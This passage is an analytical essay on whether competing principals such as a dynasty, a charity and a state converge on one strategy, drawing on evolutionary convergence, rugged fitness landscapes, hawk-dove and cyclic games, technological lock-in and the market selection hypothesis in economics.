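The reason is that a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the protein, which geneticists call epistasis. The team took sets of mutations that had worked in one protein and inserted them into others that had faced the same selection. Eleven of the 12 transfers failed, and the one that succeeded was between the two most similar proteins. Convergence by adoption may face the same problem, since a principal that copies part of a successful rival's strategy may find that it works only together with parts it did not copy. But unlike a protein, a principal can copy the whole strategy or adjust the copied part until it works.

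In one case, history also limited what the proteins could evolve to do. The team selected for binding NOXA but not BID, a pattern that had never arisen in the family's history. Human MCL-1 evolved it readily, but two laboratory variants of BCL-2 died out under the same selection, even though they had already evolved to bind both partners, as MCL-1 does. Two principals with identical results today could likewise differ in whether they can survive the next change in conditions.

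Xie and colleagues point out that large populations, strong selection and high mutation rates make evolution more repeatable, so their experiment may understate the role of chance in nature. But they selected for binding to only two partners, whereas natural proteins have to work with many others, which may have left fewer acceptable solutions.

Results from other proteins are mixed. The review *Epistasis and evolution* describes work by Park and colleagues on the DNA-binding part of steroid hormone receptors, which found that the effects of particular mutations became less predictable as the proteins diverged over 700 million years. But *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis in an α-helix of β-lactamase TEM-1*, on an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics, reports that interactions between mutations were long-lasting and could partly be recovered from distant relatives of the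 enzyme. It describes a fairly smooth landscape, which would make it easier to use what is known about one version to predict how another will evolve.

Convergence also depends on how many different solutions are available. Bull and colleagues (1997), also in the survey by Blount and colleagues, let five lineages of a very small virus adapt to high temperature on two kinds of bacteria. They identified 119 mutations, and about half were identical across several lineages. However, four of the five lineages began from the same genotype, so this is weak evidence about the effect of history.

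### Lizards, woodpeckers and aye-ayes

Even Lenski's experiment covers only tens of thousands of generations, but species in nature have often faced similar conditions for millions of years. Conway Morris relies on such cases. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, he expects that a replay of life would differ from the original mainly in minor details. The biologist George McGhee supports this view by arguing that physics and geometry allow only a limited number of solutions to a functional problem.

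There are many examples of convergence. Plants have repeatedly evolved two forms of photosynthesis that lose less water, almost always in lineages that now live in dry places. Several unrelated groups of plants on waterlogged, nutrient-poor soils have evolved pitcher-shaped leaves that trap insects. In some cases, whole communities have converged. Anole lizards on different Caribbean islands have separately evolved similar sets of species, each with legs and tails of a length that suits its habitat. In a field experiment, lizards forced to live on narrow perches evolved shorter legs.

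Other lineages do the same job with different anatomy. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both find grubs inside wood and dig them out to eat. A woodpecker hammers with its beak and extracts the grub with a long, bristly tongue, while an aye-aye gnaws with chisel-like teeth and uses a long, flexible finger. Birds had no teeth or fingers to adapt, and primates had no beak. By the same distinction used for principals, the two have converged in what they do but not in how they do it.

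It isn't clear that the aye-aye and woodpeckers have converged in performance. Nobody has measured whether the aye-aye extracts grubs as efficiently as a woodpecker, and Madagascar has no woodpeckers for it to compete with. If woodpeckers did arrive, they might displace it, or the two might coexist. Principals who compete in the same markets don't have this protection from competitors, so a strategy that is good enough in isolation could disappear when a better one arrives.

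Blount and colleagues also describe lineages that solve the same problem in different ways. Some plants evolve thorns in response to grazing animals, some evolve poisons and some become hard to see. A population can also get stuck with an inferior solution, as one of Burch and Chao's viruses may have done.

### How often does convergence fail?

Even a long list of convergent cases does not show how often convergence happens. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the Carnivora, the order that includes cats and dogs, and once each in two other groups of mammals, so at least five times in all. If six lineages had faced conditions that favored sabre teeth, five cases would be a success rate of 83%, but if 100 had, it would be 5%. Nobody knows the true number, because a lineage that faced those conditions and evolved something else leaves no obvious sign of having faced them.

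Blount and colleagues make this objection and list their own examples of types that evolved only once, including elephants, octopuses, chameleons, kiwis and the platypus. They also point to New Zealand, which has no native land mammals apart from bats. Flightless parrots, giant eagles, moas and a bat that forages partly on the ground evolved there, forming an ecosystem that looks little like any other. This is difficult to reconcile with the suggestion of some proponents of convergence that life on Earth-like planets would look much like life here.

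Their list has the same weakness as Conway Morris's. Elephants may be unique because evolution can solve the problem in other ways, or because no other lineage has faced the same problem with the same competitors. Losos similarly says in *Replaying the tape of life* (Washington University in St. Louis) that it is "not useful just to keep adding to the two lists". He thinks researchers should ask why convergence occurs in some cases and not in others.

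The answer also depends on how finely we define the outcome. Birds, bats and insects all fly, but with different wings and different aerodynamics, so they have converged on flight but not on wing structure. Similarly, two principals that own "a diversified portfolio" have converged under that description, even if one holds farmland and shipping and the other holds software companies and government bonds.

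Even so, the convergent cases are good evidence that natural selection can produce the same design from different beginnings, since five separate origins of something as specialized as sabre teeth are unlikely to be a coincidence. Experiments are better for estimating how often this happens, because researchers know how many populations could have converged. But the experiments are too varied to combine into a single rate, and Blount and colleagues chose theirs for variety, not as a representative sample.

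### Why closer relatives converge more

Across these studies, populations tend to converge more readily in performance than in the underlying traits and genes, and to converge less the further they had diverged beforehand.

The first pattern is well supported, appearing in the plant virus, the yeast and the proteins. According to The LTEE, the website of Lenski's experiment, fitness combines the effects of the underlying changes. Many combinations of small improvements can add up to the same total, and selection favors a high total whatever produced it. For principals, this suggests that similar growth rates are weak evidence of similar strategies.

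The evidence for the second pattern is more tentative. In nature, populations of one species and closely related species tend to evolve in similar ways more often than distant relatives do. When lineages converge, the same gene is also more likely to be responsible if they are closely related. But close relatives also tend to live in similar ways and may face more similar problems, so part of the pattern may not be due to history. Laboratory experiments can hold the environment constant, and Blount and colleagues find that identical founders tend to produce parallel results more often than different founders do, but they compare different studies with different organisms. Xie and colleagues measured the effect within a single system, but mainly on the proteins' sequences. Their distantly related proteins all succeeded at the task the family had performed before, and their different histories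 prevented success only at the new task.

Some principals are closer relatives in this sense than others. Two family fortunes in the same country are subject to similar laws and have similar advisers and ideas about investment, so they will probably respond to a new opportunity in similar ways. A charity and a state are less alike, because only the state can tax and conscript. They might still reach similar growth rates, each using means that the other doesn't have, as the woodpecker and the aye-aye do to reach the grub.

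## When is there a single best strategy to converge on?

The yeast, the proteins and the lizards could converge only on solutions that their environments favored, and an environment may favor more than one. The example of 5% and 4% growth had a single best strategy because it assumed that each principal's growth rate did not depend on its rival's actions or on either's size, and that the slower one could copy the faster at any time. If any of these assumptions fails, competition may never settle on one strategy, or may settle on one by luck.

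### Two changes that work only together

Suppose the dynasty's estate grows wheat and its resources grow at 4% a year. The family could plant soft fruit instead, build a cold store, or do both. Fruit rots without a cold store, and a cold store is a waste of money without fruit, but the two together would do better than wheat.

| | No cold store | Cold store |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 4% | 3% |
| Soft fruit | 2% | 6% |

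This small landscape has two peaks, at 4% and at 6%. A family that starts with wheat, makes one change at a time, and keeps only the changes that raise growth will never stop growing wheat. A neighbour who starts with fruit and no store can improve either by building the store, which takes him to 6%, or by switching to wheat, which leaves him stuck at 4%.

Natural selection has trouble crossing such a valley because a population rarely produces both changes at once, but a family can plan ahead. Suppose it builds the store first, grows at 3% for five years while the fruit trees mature, and then grows at 6%. It catches up with the wheat strategy in less than three more years. A principal often loses little by crossing, and the harder problem is knowing that something better lies on the other side, since 20 yes-or-no choices give more than a million combinations.

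Biologists call this pattern, in which each change hurts alone but the two help together, reciprocal sign epistasis. In *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) review proofs that a landscape with n peaks must contain at least n − 1 such pairs, and that a landscape can have a single peak even if almost every pair of changes behaves this way.

A third option can remove the trap. Suppose the family can also rent space in someone else's cold store. With wheat, renting raises growth to 4.2% because the family can hold back part of the harvest until prices improve. Planting fruit then raises growth to 5%, adding its own store raises it to 5.5%, and ending the rental raises it to 6%. For a family that doesn't rent, planting fruit or adding a store alone still lowers growth, but any family can now avoid that loss by renting first.

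### Kauffman's model, and firms

The biologist Stuart Kauffman developed the NK model, in which a design consists of N choices with two options each. Each choice contributes a random amount to fitness that depends on the option chosen and on K of the other choices. K controls how rugged the landscape is.

If K is 0, the choices don't interact, so setting each one to its better option leads to the single peak from any starting design. If K is N − 1, changing one choice alters every choice's contribution, so the fitness of neighbouring designs is unrelated. The probability that a design is fitter than all N of its neighbours, and is therefore a peak, is then 1/(N + 1). With 2^N designs, the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1), as *Local Optima Networks* (2014) also reports. That is about 93 peaks for 10 choices and about 50,000 for 20.

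Having more peaks matters mainly if many of them are low. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, found that for a wide class of systems the peaks within reach get closer in performance to the average design as complexity increases. Principals whose choices interlock tightly could therefore perform similarly because they all do badly, while having few choices in common.

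The management scholar Daniel Levinthal applied the idea to firms in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997). In his model, a firm's attributes interact in their effect on its performance, and firms improve by local adaptation. If there are several peaks, a firm's form at founding has a lasting effect because it influences which peak the firm finds. Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) write that local search takes firms to the nearest peak, which may be far from the best one.

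Levinthal also found that when the environment changes, firms whose attributes interact strongly fail at high rates, and the survivors tend to be those that successfully changed many attributes at once. Loosely coupled firms can adapt a piece at a time, so their survival depends much less on making such a large change. If the dynasty's fruit, cold store, lorries and contracts all depend on one another, a fall in the price of fruit could ruin it, whereas an estate with separate lines of business would drop one of them.

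A rugged landscape by itself does not keep competitors different. If two estates start at equal size, one on the 4% peak and the other on the 6% peak, the second holds about 87% of their combined resources after a century. Ruggedness affects which strategy wins, because the winner is the highest peak that any competitor happened to find. It preserves differences only if the peaks are almost equally high or the competitors draw on different resources.

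The model may also exaggerate how stuck firms are. Its firms climb the nearest peak and stop, whereas real firms in market economies keep innovating and can try to copy the whole design of a rival on a higher peak. *Pseudo-NK* argues that researchers adapted the model badly from biology, and it proposes a modified version.

### A rugged landscape that is easy to climb

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) measured nearly all of a real fitness landscape. They varied nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Each position can hold any of four letters, so there are 4^9, or 262,144, versions. The team grew bacteria carrying these versions together with the drug, and estimated the fitness of 99.7% of the versions from how much more or less common each became.

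Most versions didn't work. Among the 135,178 that were connected to working ones by single changes, the team found 514 peaks, most of them lower than the ordinary form of the gene. They then simulated a million populations, each starting from a random version and moving by single beneficial changes. Although only 74 of the peaks were high, 76.5% of the populations ended on one of them, after fewer than six steps on average. Bacteria on the high peaks resisted the drug at least 100 times as well as ordinary *E. coli*.

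The high peaks are easy to find because uphill routes lead to them from most versions of the gene. Half of the high peaks could be reached from at least 69% of all versions, while a typical low peak could be reached from only 28 versions. This is hard to picture because a walker on a three-dimensional hill has few directions to choose from, while most working versions of this gene have 27 neighbours. In Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to ‘Peak’ Fitness* (2023), the biologist Ben Kerr says that "one has to retrain one's intuition".

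Populations could easily climb to a high peak, but it was hard to predict which one. The team ran 1,000 simulated populations from each of 1,000 starting versions, and populations with the same start reached about 30 different high peaks on average. For a given start, only 36% of populations reached the most common peak. As in Lenski's flasks, the populations mostly converged in performance but not in design. Papkou and colleagues note that only some of the genetic variants found on the high peaks still protect the bacteria against a chemically modified version of the drug.

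But the finding does not generalize well. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes by Adaptive Walks*, reproduced the simulations and got a success rate of 76.4%. When they included all the measured versions of the gene, the number of peaks rose to 4,055 and the success rate fell to 69.1%. They applied the same test to five other measured landscapes, including those of a yeast gene and the part of the coronavirus that attaches to human cells. The chance of reaching the top 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9% across the six landscapes. In artificial NK landscapes of the same size as the *E. coli* one, the chance fell from 100% to 24.8% as K rose from 0 to 8.

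Li and Zhang also dispute how rugged the original landscape is. Papkou and colleagues say it has about as many peaks as a random landscape would. Li and Zhang made random landscapes by shuffling the measured fitness values, and found that the real one had only 8.7% as many peaks as the shuffled ones, or 34.6% if they shuffled only the values of working versions. By their figures, the populations climbed easily partly because the landscape was fairly smooth.

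Counting peaks may be the wrong test. Srivastava and colleagues describe a theoretical result for completely random landscapes with four options per position. If the designs are long, the average peak can be reached by uphill steps from about 53% of all designs. NK landscapes with small K have fewer peaks, yet long uphill routes across them disappear as N grows, because some pairs of changes block each other whatever the rest of the design looks like. In the dynasty's case, this would mean that fruit without its own cold store would lose money whatever else the family changed, whether it rented space, hired better staff or moved to cooler land.

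Even if there is a single peak, competitors may not converge on it, because the climb could take too long. Theorists have constructed landscapes with one peak and only 120 positions on which evolution, at one successful change per second, would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak. Srivastava and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether such landscapes exist in nature. Principals can skip steps by planning and copying, so a slow climb seems less of a worry for them than the possibility that a better combination exists that nobody has thought of.

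### When the payoff depends on rivals

A landscape with fixed heights leaves out frequency dependence, which Kauffman and Levin list among the limits of the metaphor. Firms face frequency dependence too, and *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes: Competitive Strategies in the Presence of a Common Objective* separates the fitness of an organizational form on its own from the fitness a firm experiences when rivals pursue the same market.

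The hawk-dove game, which grew out of work by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price in the 1970s, is the standard example. Two competitors meet over a prize worth V. A hawk fights for it, while a dove shares it with another dove and gives way to a hawk. The loser of a fight pays a cost C. Let V = 2 and C = 4, measured in percentage points of growth added to whatever a principal earns elsewhere. Then:

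- A hawk that meets a hawk wins half the time, and gets (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average.
- A hawk that meets a dove gets 2.
- A dove that meets a hawk gets 0.
- A dove that meets a dove gets 1.

If a fraction p of competitors are hawks and meetings are random, then on average:

hawk's payoff = −1 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − 3p

dove's payoff = 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p

The two payoffs are equal when 2 − 3p = 1 − p, so p = 1/2. In general, they are equal at p = V/C when C is larger than V. This mixture is stable because the population returns to it after a shift in either direction. If 40% are hawks, a hawk gets 0.8 and a dove 0.6, so hawks increase. If 60% are hawks, a hawk gets 0.2 and a dove 0.4, so hawks decline. The acetate and glucose specialists in Lenski's flasks coexisted in much the same way.

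At this point everyone gains 0.5, although everyone would gain 1 if all were doves. A population of doves can't last, because a single hawk among them would gain 2. Competition therefore does not always lead to the strategies that make resources grow fastest overall.

Even when payoffs depend on what rivals do, the population doesn't always settle into a mixture of strategies. Suppose fights do little damage, with C = 1. Two hawks then get 0.5 each on average, and a hawk does better than a dove whatever the mix. Everybody converges on hawk and gains 0.5, which is again half of what they would gain if everybody were a dove.

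A stable mixture doesn't require competitors to differ, either. Half of the principals could always fight while the other half always give way, or every principal could follow the same strategy of fighting half the time. The average payoffs are the same. If the roles are fixed, it may be an accident that the state became a hawk and the charity a dove. Hawks and doves grow equally fast at the equilibrium, so both sets of values survive.

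Crowding can likewise make a lower peak worth keeping, because a crowded high peak may be no more profitable than an empty low one. Prices often have this effect, since they shift with the mix of firms in a market. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a special issue of a management journal, describes a case study by Cattani, Dunbar and Shapira of a firm that kept its original identity while others searched more widely. The others found better positions but lost the distinctiveness that the firm kept.

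### Strategies that chase one another

A population may also never settle when payoffs depend on rivals. In rock-paper-scissors, each option beats one of the others and loses to the third. Among principals, raiders might beat traders by plundering them, guards might beat raiders, and traders might outgrow guards because they have no soldiers to pay.

Let a win add 1 to a competitor's growth, a loss subtract 1 and a tie change nothing. If 60% are traders, 20% raiders and 20% guards, the average payoffs are:

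traders: 0.2 − 0.2 = 0

raiders: 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4

guards: 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

Raiders spread. Once they are common, guards do well, and once guards are common, traders do well again. The three payoffs always add up to zero and the population's average payoff is also zero, so under the replicator equation the product of the three shares never changes. That product starts at 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024, so no share can fall to zero. The population also cannot reach equal thirds, where the product would be about 0.037. Because the product stays constant, the shares repeat the same cycle forever.

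This exact loop is a special case in which a win adds as much to growth as a loss takes away. If a win adds more than a loss takes away, the loops shrink towards a stable mixture of equal thirds. If a loss takes away more, the loops widen until each type in turn comes close to extinction, and in a finite population an unlucky year could then eliminate one of them. Which strategy takes over would depend on which type happened to die out first. If the guards disappear, raiders beat the traders, and if the raiders disappear, traders beat the guards.

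An observer who watched only part of the loop would see one strategy spreading at the expense of the others, and would probably call it convergence. If strategies spread through takeovers, the influence of each principal's values rises and falls with the strategy used on that principal's behalf.

### When success feeds on itself

Hawks do worse as they become common, but many technologies do better, because more users bring more experience, more compatible equipment and lower costs. Economists call this increasing returns. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of a railway gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more of its neighbours use it.

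W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models two technologies, A and B, that compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each user chooses whichever technology is more valuable to them at that moment, and each technology becomes more valuable to everyone as more people adopt it.

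Suppose a user gets 10 from the favoured technology and 8 from the other, plus 0.2 for each earlier adopter of the one they choose. At first everyone picks their favourite, so A's lead goes up or down by one at random. If A ever leads by 11, its extra adopters are worth 2.2, which is more than the 2 a user gains from their favourite. Every later user then chooses A, even those who prefer B. If B gets 11 ahead first, every later user chooses B. One of these must eventually happen, after 121 users on average, and the two are equally likely. Without the adopter bonus, the shares would approach half and half in every replay.

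The accident matters only because the two sides are evenly matched. If 60% of users preferred A, A would win in about 99% of replays. If 51% did, it would win in about 61%. So when economists attribute an outcome to small events, it helps to know how close the contest was beforehand.

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the work, Arthur (1983) concludes from the model that the market can settle on the worse technology even though everyone chooses rationally, that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not undo the result, and that knowing supply and demand isn't enough to predict the winner. The published version adds that users who correctly anticipate what others will choose can make lock-in more likely. In a passage quoted by the blog Snarkmarket, Arthur compares the process to the founder effect in genetics and warns against explaining a technology's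 dominance by looking for its "innate 'superiority'".

This kind of lock-in makes competitors converge on one strategy. Once A has won, the dynasty, the charity and the state all use it. We can see that the outcome was contingent only by comparing replays, or two groups that never interact. For example, railways that don't connect can keep different gauges permanently.

### Shares that early luck decides

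Luck can also determine competitors' long-run shares, as a process with coloured balls shows. An urn contains one red and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. The first draw raises the share of the drawn colour from 50% to 67%. By the time the urn holds 100 balls, no single draw can move the share by more than about one percentage point. The share eventually settles at a value between 0 and 100%, with every value equally likely. At any point, the expected final share equals the current share, so a lead that arises by chance in the first few draws tends to last.

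Suppose each new opportunity goes to the dynasty or the charity with a probability equal to its share of their combined resources. Even if both follow the same strategy with the same skill, one could end up with 80% of the total simply because it was lucky early on. This is path dependence in Desjardins's strict sense. Chance determines how much weight each side's values end up with, even though their strategies have converged.

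The larger colour may instead attract more than its share. For example, if the chance of drawing each colour is proportional to the square of its share, a colour with 60% of the balls has a 69% chance of being drawn. Any lead then tends to grow, and one colour ends up with nearly everything. If the larger colour attracts less than its share, the urn settles at half and half.

Increasing returns to wealth would work like the squared urn. Suppose every principal earns 4% a year plus two percentage points times its share of all resources, perhaps because large investors get better terms. A principal with 55% of resources grows at 5.1% a year, and its rival with 45% grows at 4.9%. The difference in growth rates widens as the larger principal's share rises. After about 400 years the larger principal holds 99% of resources, although both use the same strategy, because it happened to start with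 more.

There is some evidence of this among organizations. According to *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, Carroll and Harrison simulated competition between organizations, using settings based on a large body of earlier empirical work. The populations took a very long time to approach their final state, and stronger strategies often failed to displace weaker ones that had become established early.

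### The dispute about the QWERTY keyboard

Arthur's model shows that an inferior technology can win, but not that this happens often. Much of the debate about real cases has concerned the keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY layout dates from the typewriters of the 1870s, which jammed easily. Typists then learned the layout because offices had those machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s. David cites wartime US Navy experiments in which the new layout's greater speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work, but hardly anyone switched to it.

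Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy study poorly designed and suspected that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had been involved in it. A US government study in 1956 found no case for retraining typists, and later ergonomic research suggested that Dvorak's advantage was small at best. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had faced many rival layouts in its early decades, so it had not won simply by being first.

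Their economic argument is more general. Suppose A is worth 10 to each user plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter, while B is worth 4 plus 0.3. The first user chooses A, and so does everyone after that. Yet after 100 adoptions, A is worth 20 to the next user, while B would have been worth 34 with as many adopters. A company that owned B could fix this by compensating the first 20 users with a total of 63, after which B would attract users unaided. Over the first 100 users, B would yield 390 more than A. A large, known inefficiency is therefore an opportunity for profit. If a better keyboard really repaid its cost in ten days, any employer with many typists had a reason to retrain them.

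This argument seems strong against the claim that markets often stay stuck with a technology that everyone could recognize as much worse. It is weaker if nobody owns the better technology, if its owner can't recover the cost of the early subsidies, or if its advantages become visible only after wide use. It also doesn't answer part of Arthur's point, because luck could still decide which of two equally good layouts the whole world learned. IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Arthur worked on the model, nevertheless presents QWERTY's inefficiency as settled, and says the same of the VHS videotape format's victory over Beta.

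For principals who compete over centuries, the most important factor is how much worse a locked-in strategy is than the alternative. Competitors may share a slightly worse strategy indefinitely, but a much worse one gives somebody a strong incentive to find a way to switch, and a principal rich enough to cover the early losses may be able to do so alone.

| Condition | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
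| Payoffs are fixed, and uphill steps, planning or copying lead to the highest peak | One winner, the same in every replay | 5% against 4% growth |
| Payoffs are fixed, but valleys block the way to the highest peak | A winner fixed by accident, the best peak that someone happened to find | Wheat against fruit with a cold store |
| A strategy pays less as more rivals use it | A stable mixture | Hawk-dove with V = 2 and C = 4 |
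| Each strategy beats one rival strategy and loses to another, with gains equal to losses | Endless cycling | Traders, raiders and guards |
| A strategy pays more as more rivals use it | A winner fixed by accident, unless one side starts with a clear advantage | Arthur's competing technologies |
| Each competitor's chance of the next gain equals its current share | A mixture fixed by accident | The urn with one ball added per draw |

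## Does competition leave only profit-maximizing firms?

Economists have long argued that competition eventually leaves only profit-maximizing firms, because firms that earn less than the maximum lose ground to firms that earn it. This is called the market selection hypothesis. If it holds for firms, it gives some reason to expect principals to converge in strategy too, since a firm that earns the highest possible profit and reinvests it grows as fast as it can.

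Suppose the dynasty, the charity and the state each own a bakery. The three bakeries make a loaf for 80, 90 and 95 cents, and a method that nobody has tried would make it for 70. Competition will leave only profit maximizers if:

1. firms differ in how they operate, and each keeps its method long enough for the results to show;
2. at least one firm uses the most profitable method;
3. profitable firms expand, while firms that lose money shrink or close;
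4. the most profitable method stays the most profitable as its users grow;
5. all this happens faster than conditions change.

The bakeries already fail to meet these conditions, because nobody bakes for 70 cents. The writers whom economists usually cite for the hypothesis disagreed about how much this matters.

### Alchian, Enke and Friedman

Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, made the weakest claim, that a firm survives if it makes a profit, whether or not it could have made more. If a loaf sells for a dollar, all three bakeries survive. If the price falls to 92 cents, the state's bakery closes and the other two survive. Alchian compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if nobody tries hard.

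A firm also doesn't need to know what it is doing. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road, and an observer might call them far-sighted. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes although no traveller has changed course. Similarly, a rise in wages can lower the average number of workers per machine even if every manager ignores it, because the firms with the most workers per machine are the most likely to close. Alchian called this "adoption" by the environment, but in the terms used here it is takeover, since no firm changes.

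Long success is also weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when both players have won equally often. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years, and a dozen pairs of their heirs are still playing after a thousand. (The standard formula gives slightly fewer, about 80 and 8.) A bakery that has lasted a century may therefore have been lucky, and we can't judge without knowing how many bakeries opened at the same time.

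*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's performance is the sum of skill and luck. If luck persists from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme, the best results come increasingly from lucky firms, and selection can even end up disfavouring the most skilled firms.

Alchian then added deliberate behaviour. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a standard mark-up or advertising policy, and some copy badly and stumble on something better. But he doubted that trial and error would lead a firm to the best method. He compares the firm to a near-sighted grasshopper that can climb the rock it is sitting on but may never reach the top of the heap. The wheat-growing family with no cold store has the same problem. If conditions keep changing, a firm can't tell whether its last change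 was an improvement.

Stephen Enke (1951) made a stronger claim for industries in which firms compete actively. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes his argument that only firms that have "almost or completely" optimized, whether through luck or skill, will earn enough to survive. In the example, bakeries expand and new ones open as long as a loaf earns a profit, which pushes the price down towards 80 cents. Then only the dynasty's bakery and any that match its costs remain. Enke excluded isolated monopolies, where nothing pushes the price down.

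Milton Friedman (1953) used selection to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. Critics had objected that managers do not calculate as economic models assume. Friedman replied that a manager may act out of habit or by chance, but that a firm prospers when its behaviour happens to match informed profit maximization and otherwise tends to lose resources. He concluded that economists could assume maximization because it summarizes the conditions for survival.

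Friedman's claim follows from Alchian's only if competition is as fierce as Enke assumed and somebody has found the 70-cent method. Alchian was unwilling to assume either. He called it "very implausible" to equate positive profits with maximum profits by assuming perfect competition, and thought that an economist who expects firms to converge on the ideal response may be "pushing his luck too far". Later writers often blur these differences. Econlib's biography of Alchian, for example, credits him with the view that surviving firms came close to maximizing profits, which is nearer to what Enke wrote.

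### Penrose's objection

Edith Penrose, an economist who later wrote an influential theory of how firms grow, criticized the comparison with biology in 1952. She argued that animals are bound to compete because they produce more offspring than their environment can feed, whereas people open more bakeries than a town can support because they want to make money. A theory that sets motives aside therefore can't explain the competition it relies on. She also thought that calling innovations chance mutations left them unexplained, since people usually innovate on purpose.

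Alchian replied the next year that his theory did not depend on biology, and that he had used the comparison only to make the theory clearer. This seems right, since the conditions listed above involve no genes or offspring, and his 1950 article explicitly allows for people who pursue goals. But Penrose's point about motives still matters, because how hard firms compete depends on what their owners want. If the charity and the state are content to break even, the dynasty's bakery may face little pressure to improve.

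Levallois (2011), in *Why Were Biological Analogies in Economics "A Bad Thing"?*, finds that she also criticized such analogies because she suspected them of a conservative bias, like that of social Darwinism. Levallois connects this suspicion with her defence of the scholar Owen Lattimore against McCarthyism.

### Growth out of past profits

Alchian did not explain how a successful method persists and spreads. Sidney Winter offered a mechanism in articles of 1964 and 1971 and in a 1982 book with Richard Nelson. A firm pays for its expansion out of retained profits, so the firm with the highest profit rate grows fastest and eventually dominates.

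In the example, suppose a loaf always sells for a dollar, each bakery starts with the same amount of money, and each spends all its revenue on the next year's baking. The dynasty's money grows by a factor of 1/0.80, or 1.25, every year. The charity's grows by 1/0.90, or about 1.11, and the state's by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. After 20 years the dynasty's bakery has about 89% of the total, so it has taken over even though the other two have also grown and neither has gone bankrupt.

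According to Blume and Easley's survey, the result depends on Nelson and Winter's assumptions that prices are fixed and that all firms have access to the same technology. Because prices are fixed, a bakery's growth does not depend on how much the others bake, so the most profitable method in the first year is still the most profitable in the twentieth. Because technology is shared, the same method is best for every bakery. If the charity's ovens suited rye and the dynasty's suited wheat, their best methods could differ.

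The assumption that prices stay fixed becomes hard to believe as the firms grow. In the example, the bakeries produce about 35 times as much bread after 20 years, and no town will buy that much at the original price. Nelson and Winter recognized this problem and warned that the ranking of methods by profitability might change with market conditions.

### A firm that maximizes dividends eventually fails

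A firm can fail because it maximizes profits, even if it has no rivals. Alchian pointed out that "maximize profits" is an incomplete instruction under uncertainty, since one choice may offer a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of loss. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, make the instruction precise by defining profit as the expected total of everything the firm pays its owners, with later payments discounted at the market interest rate. They do not use earnings because a firm that maximized earnings would never pay its owners anything.

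In their model, a firm holds a reserve of capital. Random gains and losses change its size, the owners take dividends out of it, and the firm fails if the reserve reaches zero. A bigger reserve makes failure less likely but delays payment to the owners. Beyond some level, another dollar in the reserve is worth less to them than a dollar paid out. The best policy is therefore to pay nothing while the reserve is below that level and to pay out everything above it.

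This policy is certain to end in bankruptcy. The reserve never rises above the chosen level, so there is always some chance that a run of losses will use it up. However small this chance is in any decade, such a run will eventually happen.

Suppose a firm earns 1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of 2 million, so it loses money in roughly three years out of ten. The interest rate is 5%. By Dutta and Radner's formulas, the firm should pay out everything above a reserve of about 8.4 million. The table compares this policy with a fixed dividend of 0.5 million a year, starting from 8.4 million in both cases.

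| | Pays out everything above 8.4 million | Pays a fixed 0.5 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of expected dividends | 20 million | 9.4 million |
| Chance of surviving 500 years | Less than 2% | 88% |
| Chance of never failing | 0% | 88% |

The first firm lasts 121 years on average. The second usually survives because it adds an average of half a million a year to its reserve, so after a few decades an ordinary run of losses no longer threatens it.

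Dutta and Radner show that investors would refuse to fund the second firm only under special conditions, even though the first is worth more than twice as much to them. The firms with the best prospects can use only so much capital, and the rest must go to less profitable ones. In the example, investors who require a 5% return would put up 8.4 million for dividends worth 9.4 million if nothing better were on offer. A firm with good prospects therefore has room to do something other than maximize profit. All the money would go to maximizers only if rivals could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit.

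Dutta and Radner prove that even if new firms keep entering, in the long run practically none of the surviving firms will have been maximizing profits. For example, suppose ten dividend maximizers and one firm with a fixed dividend start up every year. The maximizers last 121 years on average, so their number levels off at about 1,200. The number of firms with fixed dividends keeps rising and passes 1,200 after about 1,400 years.

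There are reasons for caution besides the time this takes. Firms in trouble can often raise new money, although Dutta and Radner argue that if raising it costs more each time, the owners will eventually give up. Their basic model also leaves out takeover bids. A firm that has paid a fixed dividend for 500 years would hold a reserve of roughly 250 million while earning 1 million a year, and somebody would surely try to buy it and pay out the cash. Dutta and Radner accept that cheap takeovers would limit such hoarding.

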